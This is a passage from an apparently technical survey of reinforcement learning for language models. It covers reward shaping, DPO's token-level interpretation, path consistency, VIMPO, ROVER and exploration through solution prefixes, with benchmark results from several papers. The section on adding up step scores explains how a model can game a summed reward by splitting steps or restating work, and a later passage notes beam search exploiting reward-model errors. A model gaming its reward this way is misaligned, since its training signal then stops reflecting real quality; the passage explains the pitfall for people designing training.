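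A weaker claim does hold. Whenever a correct response exists, the best response under the new reward is also correct, because every correct response scores at least 0.8 and every wrong one scores 0. This meets the condition that Wu and colleagues give, but only because the environment is deterministic. If tools could fail at random, a method that works 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 would average 0.88, which is higher than the 0.82 for a method that always works with a quality of 0.1. A similar trade-off can arise during training, since the model's own choices are random.

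Despite the error in the theorem, the method raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points over rewarding correctness alone, on science and mathematics benchmarks with three models. These gains came from changing the goal. If the bonus had left the totals unchanged, GRPO would have cancelled it and the method would have had no effect.

### Mismatched discounts

The discount factor in the shaping formula must match the learner's. If the learner doesn't discount but the shaping reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with γ < 1, the potentials no longer cancel, and each prefix between the prompt and the end adds −(1 − γ)Φ(prefix) to the total. This term penalizes each extra token when Φ is positive and rewards it when Φ is negative.

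This could easily happen with the network in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, which predicts how much of a response is still to come. Every token costs 1 − γ, so the discounted cost of n remaining tokens is

−(1 − γⁿ)

The prediction is always between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.999, it is about −0.10 with 100 tokens to go and −0.63 with 1,000 to go. The paper proposes using the prediction as a potential, which would reward a token for bringing the end closer. The paper sets the potential to 0 at the end and requires the discounts to match, so the total reward would not favour short responses.

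With mismatched discounts, the bonus would have the opposite of its intended effect. If the predictions were accurate and the learner didn't discount, the leftover terms would add about 0.37 to a 1,000-token response and 0.005 to a 100-token one.

The paper's experiments do not include any reinforcement learning. They use the predictions to steer a model while it writes:

- With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering raised a score for hitting an exact length from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100.
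- On MATH500, a set of competition problems, steering gave 45.6% accuracy at an average of 306 tokens. Making the model more likely to stop at every step gave 28.6% at 307 tokens.
- On AIME 2025, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.0% with an average of 6,595 tokens. Steering brought it down to 5,611 tokens and 54.2%, against 5,599 tokens and 51.3% for a version trained with a length penalty.

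The last comparison covers only 30 problems, so a gap of three points could be chance. The network clearly encodes some information about the remaining length, but nobody has yet shown that using this information as a potential speeds up training. The potential would have no effect with GRPO's single score per response.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential learned from the model's own responses goes out of date as the model changes, so a trainer may want to keep updating it. The two 2026 papers disagree about whether the standard guarantee still holds in that case. *Length Value Model* warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly and recommends freezing the potential. Müller and Kudenko write that it still holds, and they retrain their potential throughout.

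*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that the potential function can change over time without changing the goal, under one condition. A state's potential is added to the sum when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and both entries must use the state's potential on arrival. They then cancel, even if the function changes later. The proof covers discounted problems that never end. For finished responses, the potential at the end must also remain 0.

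So Müller and Kudenko are right that the goal stays the same. In language-model training, the condition is easy to meet by scoring each complete response with a single saved copy of the potential. The condition fails if the system scores steps while the model is still writing and updates the potential partway through. If a prefix's potential is 0.6 on arrival and 0.7 on departure, the response loses 0.1 solely because of the update.

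Shaping shifts each response's total reward by −Φ(prompt), so a group comparison of responses to the same prompt is valid only if all of them were scored with the same copy of Φ, or if Φ(prompt) is always 0.

Freezing the potential still helps in practice, because a critic trained on shaped rewards has to relearn V − Φ whenever Φ changes. Devlin and Kudenko also show that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold for a potential that changes during training, because no choice of starting values reproduces the effect of the later changes.

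### Adding up step scores

A simpler mistake is to use the potential itself as the reward at every step, instead of its change. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these two forms of reward on a walking robot. For text, suppose a grader scores every step of a solution 0.9 and the trainer adds up the scores. A solution with five steps then gets 4.5, and one with twenty steps gets 18.

The model can therefore raise its total by splitting one step into two or restating what it has already shown. A prefix never recurs, so the model can't return to an earlier state as the cyclist did by riding in circles, but it can always write another sentence that scores 0.9.

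Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end. They had a language model write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds, without requiring the rewards to be potential-based. On a task that involved avoiding lava, the average success rate fell from 64.4% without the extra rewards to 38.2% with them.

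On a harder task, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time without extra rewards. After the language model had revised its rewards using measurements from short training runs, the success rate reached 97.6%.

Intermediate rewards that aren't guaranteed to preserve the goal can be worth the risk when the learner almost never gets the final score. Potential-based shaping can't help GRPO in that situation, because responses to the same prompt that all score 0 still have the same total reward after shaping.

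## Using the model's own probabilities as rewards and values

Restarts, critics and potentials all use values from outside the model. When training penalizes divergence from the reference model, the model's own probabilities can provide these values instead. If training reaches the optimum, the change in a token's probability relative to the reference model measures that token's advantage.

### From a penalty to values

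The penalized objective is

E[ R − β ∑ log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) ]

where π_ref is the reference model, the sum runs over the tokens of the response, and β sets the price of moving away. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

We can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the response. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward after choosing token a and continuing optimally, minus the penalties on later tokens. At each prefix, the model should pick the probabilities that maximize

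∑ π(a | s) [ Q*(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) ]

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The maximum is β log Z(s), which is the soft value V*(s). V*(s) is close to the average of Q* under the reference model when β is large, and close to the Q* of the best token when β is small.

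Taking logarithms gives β log(π*/π_ref) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which holds even in a game with dice. The next step uses determinism. Only one prefix can follow each token, so Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s'), and

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

With random transitions, the equation would generally fail for any particular next state. When we add up the equation over a response, the soft values in the middle cancel:

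∑ β log(π*/π_ref) = R − V*(prompt)

In the two-token example, take the starting model as the reference and set β = 0.5. The soft value is 0.5 × log(0.8e² + 0.2) ≈ 0.905 after a, 0.412 after b, and 0.717 at the prompt. The log-ratios, multiplied by β, are:

| Response | Score | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | +0.188 | +0.095 | 0.283 |
| ab | 0 | +0.188 | −0.905 | −0.717 |
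| ba | 1 | −0.305 | +0.588 | 0.283 |
| bb | 0 | −0.305 | −0.412 | −0.717 |

Every sum is the score minus 0.717. The numbers differ from the earlier advantages because they describe the optimal model instead of the starting one and include the penalty. The optimal model starts with "a" 73% of the time. It scores 1 in 88% of its responses, up from 50%, and the penalty keeps that share from reaching 100%.

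### The optimal policy as a conditional probability

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that this kind of control is exact probabilistic inference when the dynamics are deterministic. An imaginary judge makes the idea concrete. The judge approves every correct response and approves a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), which is about 0.135 here. If the starting model writes many responses and we keep only the approved ones, the share of aa among them is

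0.4 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) ≈ 0.70

The optimal policy also writes aa with probability 0.70. In general, its probability of writing a response equals the reference model's probability of writing that response, conditional on the judge's approval. The soft value of a prefix is β times the logarithm of the probability that the judge approves the response when the reference model completes it from that prefix, plus a constant.

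If we looked only at the wins in a dice game, lucky rolls would also seem more common than they are, but players can't choose their rolls. Levine therefore holds the dynamics fixed in that case and uses variational inference, an approximation.

The reference model strongly shapes the result. The optimal policy still writes aa four times as often as ba, as the reference model did, because both are correct and the judge gives them the same score.

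### Direct Preference Optimization, token by token

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one of the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Both responses share the same V*(prompt), so it cancels:

R(preferred) − R(other) = β log(π*/π_ref)(preferred) − β log(π*/π_ref)(other)

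For aa and bb, the right side is 0.283 + 0.717 = 1, the true difference in score. A trainer can therefore fit the model's probabilities directly to the preferences, without using a reward model or sampling new responses.

The original derivation treated the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from the token-level MDP. As with the policy gradient, treating each token as an action instead of the whole response doesn't change training. But the new derivation shows that, at the optimum, each token's scaled log-ratio is its advantage, measured with soft values.

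Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a model that writes nonsense. For any model π, we can choose β log(π/π_ref) as the reward for each token, which makes every soft value zero and π optimal. The result therefore leaves open whether training on preferences leads to a useful reward.

Their evidence was mostly qualitative. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a "management" one. The token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) examined a different pair of responses and found that the token rewards were nearly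 uniform. These rewards identified several wrong tokens but missed subtler differences. Neither example shows how often the method works.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested what the identity implies for search. Rearranging it shows that the continuation with the highest combined reward, reference log-probability and remaining soft value is the one most likely under the optimal policy. Beam search approximates the search for this continuation by keeping several of the most likely partial responses at each step. Keeping five raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge on 256 prompts. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

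The identity also helps explain why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example, the average is 0.5 × 0.283 − 0.5 × 0.717 = −0.217. Trainers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO, which makes those responses typical of it. The average log-ratio of the preferred responses should then be negative too, if the fine-tuned model has learned their distribution well.

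### What the log-ratios leave open

The log-ratio is an advantage, so it differs from the token's reward by a potential-based shaping term, with the soft value as the potential. We therefore can't infer from the log-ratios which token a teacher meant to reward.

A bigger problem is that DPO fits only the sums. Suppose the preference data compare only aa with bb. The optimal policy fits these data exactly, but so does a model that raises the probability of starting with a from 0.5 to 0.88 without changing how it generates the second token. This model gives all the credit to the first token, although the score depends only on the second. It also rates the wrong response ab above the correct response ba, and it succeeds 73% of the time instead of 88%.

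Comparisons covering all four responses would rule out this model. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the split between tokens depends heavily on how the network generalizes.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call token credits of this kind "only weakly identified". They keep the log-ratios but train the model so that, at every prefix, the average log-ratio so far predicts whether the response ends correctly. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a method locates errors in the steps of a solution, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 27.8 with DPO and 25.4 with a method that fits the sum of the log-ratios to the final result. Average accuracy after GRPO training was 16.3 with these signals and 14.0 with DPO's.

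In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced another weakness to token probabilities. They compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. The log-ratio rewards were usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, because raising the probability of one wording doesn't necessarily raise the probability of another, and may lower it. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, the log-ratio rewards did as well or better.

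Another experiment tested whether log-ratio models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. The task was to recognize a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratio model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but produced no correct routes. This is possible because a log-ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny.

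The identity is exact only at the optimum. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every log-ratio is zero. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their rewards throughout a DPO run. The ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. Using rewards from an early checkpoint would therefore emphasize many of the wrong tokens.

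### Path consistency

Training on this identity predates its use in language models. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the policy for staying random. Apart from a fixed bonus per step, this is the same as a penalty for departing from a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. They proved that the identity holds along every sequence of actions, however the actions were chosen, and conversely that if a policy and a value function satisfy it for every state and action, both are optimal.

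Path Consistency Learning (PCL) is a training method based on this identity. For a stretch of experience, it computes the difference between the identity's two sides and adjusts the policy and the value function to reduce the squared difference. Old experience and expert demonstrations are as valid for this training as fresh samples. In a second version, a single network provides both the policy and the values.

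Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on a randomly generated decision tree 20 levels deep and on small tasks such as copying, reversing and adding sequences. PCL matched or beat a standard actor-critic method and clearly beat Q-learning on the harder tasks. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up called Trust-PCL replaced the randomness bonus with relative entropy, also called KL divergence. Language models are now trained with this form of penalty.

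Squaring the difference does not bias the gradient in text generation, because the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. In a random environment, an unbiased gradient needs two independent samples of the next state, a difficulty that *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) calls the double sampling problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, applied the identity to whole responses. Their method, TBRM, minimizes the square of

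V(prompt) − R/β + ∑ log(π/π_ref)

where V is the soft value divided by β. They compare it with several related methods, which differ mainly in how they handle the prompt's value. PCL learns it, and DPO cancels it by comparing two responses. The method behind Kimi k1.5, a language model from 2025, estimates it by averaging exp(R/β) over several responses and taking the logarithm. That estimate is unbiased before the logarithm if the responses come from the reference model, but the method samples them from the current one. TBRM computes the value from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits are free to encode a value as well.

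TBRM therefore needs only one response per prompt. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and four responses per prompt, it averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. With one response, it scored about 1.3 points below four-response GRPO but trained 3.1 times as fast. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the optimal policy using data from any source, if the data cover the relevant prefixes and the network can represent the optimal values.

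### VIMPO: the same idea with ordinary values

Value-Implicit Policy Optimization (VIMPO), which Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, propose as an alternative to GRPO, uses ordinary values. These count only the expected reward, without subtracting future penalties. The identity then gains a term:

β log(π/π_ref) = r + V(s') − V(s) + β KL(s)

KL(s) is the average log-ratio over the possible next tokens at prefix s. Moving it to the other side gives the token's advantage:

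A(s, a) = β log(π/π_ref) − β KL(s)

This averages zero at every prefix, as an advantage should. A training step then works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to a prompt, score them, and use the group's average as an estimate of the prompt's value.
2. For each response, add up A over its tokens. By the identity, the total should equal the response's score minus the group average, so the value loss is half the squared difference.
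3. Use each token's A, rescaled across the batch, as the advantage in a PPO-style update of the same model.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, and the gradient of the value loss is the policy gradient with a group-average baseline, multiplied by β. As the log-ratios grow to account for the score, the gradient shrinks. The value loss gives every token in a response the same weight, as GRPO does.

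Only the third step treats tokens differently from one another, and it doesn't use the score. It further raises the probability of tokens whose probability has already grown more than average relative to the reference model. If the value loss has credited the wrong token, this step will amplify the mistake. In tests, adding the third step to the value loss sped up learning and moved the model further from its reference.

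The policy given by the VIMPO condition also differs slightly from the optimum of the penalized objective, because the condition doesn't account for penalties on later tokens when setting each token's probability. In the two-token example, the policy would choose a as the first token 65% of the time instead of 73%, because the condition leaves out the large penalty for recovering after b. The experiments used β = 0.0005, so the difference in value was probably small.

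Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. In a second experiment, they flipped each correctness label with a probability of 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, noisy labels | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
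| VIMPO, noisy labels | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

The noisy runs stopped after 200 steps, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first two rows. VIMPO scored higher on every benchmark in both conditions. But each result comes from a single run, and Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two extra settings but not the settings it shares with GRPO. They also did not compare it with PPO. To compute the KL term, VIMPO needs the full next-token distributions of both models at every prefix, which could take a lot of computing resources for larger models.

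After the noise test flips labels, a correct answer still earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.25, so the average policy gradient keeps its direction at half the strength. The test therefore mainly measures how well each method handles a noisier gradient. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO handles it better because its token-level update doesn't depend directly on individual labels. But their GRPO runs had no reference-model penalty, so VIMPO's pull towards the reference model may also have helped. Adding a comparable penalty to GRPO would help separate the two explanations.

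## Exploring when the transitions are known

Everything covered so far assumes that some responses succeed. Advantages, baselines and log-ratios all come from differences in score, and there are no differences when a model always fails. Exploration is the problem of finding the first successes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, much of exploration goes into finding out what actions do. A robot has to push a door to learn whether it opens, and a gambler has to pull a lever many times to estimate its average payout. A language model doesn't have to try a token to learn which prefix comes next, because the transitions are known. It also doesn't have to retest a response that a consistent grader scored 0, because the transitions are deterministic and the score will be the same. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*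 that these two properties make the problem statistically equivalent to a bandit with a different prompt each time.

Reinforcement learning must still search for a correct response among exponentially many wrong ones, since knowing that each token extends the text doesn't help to find a proof, for example.

Visit counts, a classic aid to exploration, are of little use here. A common method adds a bonus of 1/√n to the reward when the agent reaches a state for the nth time, which encourages it to explore new rooms in a maze. But two sampled responses soon diverge and share no prefixes after that, so almost every later prefix has n = 1 and gets the full bonus. Gibberish therefore gets the same bonus as a good idea of the same length, and a 1,000-token response gets about ten times the bonus of a 100-token one. To be useful, the counts would have to group prefixes that share a feature, such as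 the final answer or the position in a puzzle.

### The chance that every rollout fails

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^N:

| Success rate p | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |

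When every response in a group fails, each reward equals the group average, so GRPO's update for that problem is zero. At a success probability of p = 0.001, this happens to 94% of groups of 64. The average gradient is still correct, but the trainer must generate about 1,000 responses for each success.

Such problems are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a standard set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than half of them even once.

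They then collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and tried the usual remedies. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less certain of its next token, did not increase that share, and the model's token choices became uncontrollably random. Loosening the upper clipping limit had much the same result.

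Choosing tokens more randomly easily produces new text but rarely a new line of reasoning, probably because the chance of a mistake accumulates over a long response. If the extra randomness adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 1,000 tokens, only about 0.004% of responses avoid one.

Qu and colleagues also tried optimizing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

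k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

This gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. When p is close to zero, it is about k times as large, but estimating it still requires sampling a correct response. In their experiments, larger values of k worsened performance.

Adding easier problems didn't help either. The number of hard problems solved rose faster at first but levelled off below the number reached by training on hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward, and this hinders progress on the others.

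### Searching one step at a time

A trainer that has a correct solution can start the model partway through it. If a problem has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.5, and only a complete solution is rewarded, then the chance of success from the prompt is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Training can start by giving the model the first nine steps of a solution, from which half of its attempts succeed. Once the model has learned the tenth step, it gets only the first eight, and so on until it starts from the prompt. If it masters each step before moving on, every stage begins with a success rate of about 0.5, so the first success takes two attempts on average. Reaching a first success in all ten stages therefore takes an average of about 20 attempts, compared with 1,024 to find one complete solution from the prompt.

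Learning a step usually takes more than one success, but 100 attempts per stage would give the trainer at least 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, instead of about one. The learning also doesn't have to be perfect. If the model completes each of the last nine steps only 90% of the time, the final stage still begins with a success rate of 0.5 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.19.

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) give the general argument that one search with success rate p^n becomes n searches with success rates of about p. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case version in *Reuse your FLOPs*. For some reward and starting model, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with response length in ordinary training, but only polynomially when training from prefixes.

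The saving depends on having a solution already, so that most of the search has been done, and on being able to restart from any point in it. Determinism also guarantees that every prefix of a correct solution can lead to success, since appending the rest of that solution always works. A position from a won backgammon game offers no such guarantee, because the win may have depended on the dice.

Without a solution, the trainer can branch from the model's own attempts, as TreeRL does at uncertain tokens. But if it chooses the branching points without regard to what follows, each new ending is still correct with probability p. Branching then mainly saves tokens, and halving the tokens per response barely helps when p is 0.001. Branching at uncertain tokens makes the endings more varied, but they all contain any mistake made before the branch.

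A prefix from a successful attempt is a better starting point. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a problem about the surface area of a cube with three tunnels through it, where most attempts did not account for the tunnels intersecting. Restarting from part of a correct attempt raised the number of correct answers from two to four out of eight. A change that small could be due to chance, and the method needs at least one correct attempt to start from.

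### Experiments with solution prefixes

Amani and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task where random search almost never succeeds. The input is 16 random bits. For each one, the model writes a bit of its choice and then a check bit, which depends on the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. A random output in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct.

Their method, AdaBack, reveals part of a solution and adjusts the amount for each problem. If the average reward is below a threshold, it reveals more next time. Otherwise, it reveals less. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 training steps from 1,024 examples. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got past the 0.1 reward for correct formatting. R3, an older method that mixes all prefix lengths from the start, reached a reward of only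 0.8 after more than 16,000 steps.

The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. On pairs of GSM8K problems joined into one, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.2% with AdaBack, 42.7% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and 0% with reinforcement learning alone. AdaBack did not help models that could already solve nearly all the training problems.

PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues' method, can get its solutions from the model itself. They chose 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all of 512 attempts, then kept sampling from the model until it solved each one. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on the prefixes together with the original problems. The model received no updates on the prefix tokens, so it never learned to imitate them directly.

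Accuracy on AIME 2025, with no prefixes given, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. On the training problems, PrefixRL was about twice as compute-efficient as fine-tuning on the same solutions and then running reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to find the solutions.

Training only on problems with prefixes also improved performance on the same problems without them. The ten-step argument doesn't explain this, so the improvement must come from the network generalizing from one prefix to another. The model also did more than copy the prefixes. On one problem, it initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in nearly 90% of its attempts, because many of the prefixes mentioned it. During training, it gradually replaced that theorem with another that it had used less than 2% of the time.

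Qu and colleagues have evidence about how learning transfers from problems with hints to problems without them. Their method, POPE, gives the model a short piece of a human solution as a hint and instructs the model to build on it. When they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint, it did better with hints and worse without them. They conclude that the transfer happens partly because the model goes back over the hint, which brings it close to states it could reach unaided. With the normal instruction, accuracy on AIME 2025 and a similar competition was as high as 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

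A fixed prefix becomes too easy as the model improves. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the prefix length throughout training to keep the success rate near 50%, then removes the prefixes. A 0-or-1 score varies most at p = 0.5, so groups with that success rate have the most contrast. With Qwen3-1.7B and equal training compute, accuracy on unseen hard problems was:

| Training | Accuracy |
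|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per problem | 30.1% |
| GRPO, 16 responses per problem | 31.7% |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% |
| Adjusted prefixes | 48.2% |

Targets of 37.5% and 62.5% gave results within the margin of error of the main result, but a target of 12.5% lowered accuracy to 41.9%. The compute totals exclude the measurements used to set the initial prefix lengths. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule that reveals one more segment of the solution after a round with no successes and hides one after a round with at least one success.

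The same approach works in reverse when a problem is too easy. If nearly every response succeeds, the rewards within the group again differ little. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) therefore starts the model from prefixes of its own failed answers, chosen so that it still reaches a correct answer about half the time.

### ROVER and the values of a random policy

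*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves a result that seems to make exploration much simpler. The theorem concerns the Q-values of a policy that picks every token with equal probability. Always choosing the token with the highest Q-value is optimal if the transitions are deterministic, the states form a tree, the length is limited, and the only reward is a final score of 0 or 1.

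In the proof, Q(s, a) is the probability that random typing after token a will produce a correct response. It is positive if at least one correct response begins that way and zero otherwise. If the prompt has a correct response, some first token has a positive Q, so the token with the highest Q does too, and a correct response is still possible after choosing it. The same argument applies at every later prefix. At the last token, a positive Q means that the finished response is correct.

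The proof uses only whether each Q-value is zero or positive, so the uniform policy can be replaced by any fixed policy that gives every token some probability, including the starting language model. In the two-token example, the language model's Q-values for the first token are 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. Choosing the token with the highest Q-value at each step gives aa, which is correct. Under the uniform policy, both first tokens have a Q-value of 0.5, and either can still lead to a correct response.

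The argument also works when different paths can lead to the same state, so that the states don't form a tree. Chess against a program that always gives the same reply is an example, provided that the game has a move limit and the state includes the number of moves left. The argument does require deterministic transitions, because if they are random, a positive chance of success may depend on luck.

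The theorem also fails for graded rewards. Suppose one first token leads to scores of 1 and 0, and another leads to 0.6 and 0.6. The uniform values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the rule chooses the second token and misses the best response. Even a small reward for correct formatting could have this effect, by giving a branch with no correct answers a higher value than a branch with a few.

The larger problem is estimating the values, since we can use the theorem only once we have them, and by then the search is over. He et al. illustrate the theorem with strings of three letters from a four-letter alphabet, where 4 of the 64 strings are correct. With a real vocabulary, there are more than 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. Even if 10^100 of them were correct, sampling tokens at random would not produce one in any feasible number of attempts. The starting model's values are much larger, but when p is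 0.001, most estimates from a few dozen samples will still be zero.

### What the ROVER algorithm does

The practical algorithm, also called ROVER, doesn't sample from a uniform policy. It samples eight responses per problem from the current model and subtracts the group's average score from each score, giving a centred reward r̃. It then defines

Q(s, a) = ρ log(π(a | s) / π_old(a | s))

where π_old is the model that wrote the responses and ρ is set to 1. Training moves each Q towards

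r̃ + (average of Q(s', a') over all tokens a' in the vocabulary)

The uniform policy appears in the algorithm only as an average over the vocabulary. The algorithm also gives r̃ to every token instead of only the last, so it would not compute the uniform policy's values even with unlimited data.

At the first update after sampling, the current and old models are identical and every Q is zero. The gradient is then r̃ ∇ log π, the same as GRPO's without division by the standard deviation. The mathematics experiments used four updates per batch, and the extra term affects the later ones. The term is negative when the model's next-token distribution at s' has moved further from uniform since sampling, so it reduces the credit for tokens that lead to states where the model has become more certain.

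That probably explains why the term preserves variety. When He and colleagues removed it, the model's entropy and response length collapsed, and pass@k fell sharply. Performance was stable when they multiplied the term by anything from 0.2 to 1, but dropped when they used 5.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, ROVER beat the best competing method by 8.2 points on pass@1 and 16.8 points on pass@256, averaged over three sets of competition problems. Across seven benchmarks, its average pass@1 was 48.4%, compared with 41.1% for DAPO. The gain was much smaller with the 4-billion-parameter model, where ROVER scored 36.5% and GRPO scored 35.3%. The results on the larger model are impressive, but they support a policy gradient method with a term that preserves variety, not valuing a random policy.

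### What the starting model has to contain

Since the samples come from the model, its starting probabilities determine how long the search takes. Foster and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the largest value over all responses of

π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π* is the best policy under a reference-model penalty. In the two-token example with β = 0.5, the correct responses become about 1.8 times as likely, so the coefficient is 1.8. If the reference model succeeds with probability 0.001 and the best policy nearly always succeeds, it is at least about 1,000.

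They study a simplified model in which policies depend linearly on a fixed set of features and the learner can obtain responses only by sampling. In the worst case, the number of samples an algorithm needs grows in proportion to the coefficient, up to a limit set by the penalty, unless the algorithm grades a large share of all possible responses. A better training objective can't remove this requirement.

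The number of responses that need grading can be far smaller than the number drawn. The SpannerSampling algorithm first draws many responses and sends one for grading only if its features differ enough from those of the responses already graded. This saves little when a computer checks answers instantly, but could save a great deal when grading requires an expert or a laboratory test.

Resets can also reduce the number of samples needed. Foster and colleagues show that, under stronger assumptions about what the model can represent, exploring token by token replaces the coefficient for whole responses with one for single tokens. If each step in the ten-step example counts as one action, the coefficient is 1,024 for the whole solution and 2 for each step.

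*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) examines when learning from rewards beats imitating correct solutions. In its analysis, the starting model must produce responses of varying quality and have a reasonable chance of scoring above its own average. The model doesn't meet these conditions on mathematics problems it always fails, which may be why a few borrowed steps help so much there.

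### Does training find solutions the starting model could not?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. The paper compares models by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Trained models usually do better with one attempt, but the starting model often catches up or overtakes them when both get many attempts.

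Later measurements show the same pattern. He and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after ProRLv2, a training run that used about 16,000 GPU-hours. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Benchmark | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.3 | 52.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.3 | 35.2 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
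| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 90.6 | 97.3 | 96.1 |

Accuracy with one attempt rose by 8 to 23 points, while accuracy with 64 attempts hardly changed. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DAPO was less accurate on AIME 2025 than the untrained model when both had more than four attempts.

Pass@k can fall even as average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. With 64 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves both, so pass@64 is nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the second, average accuracy rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to about 53%.

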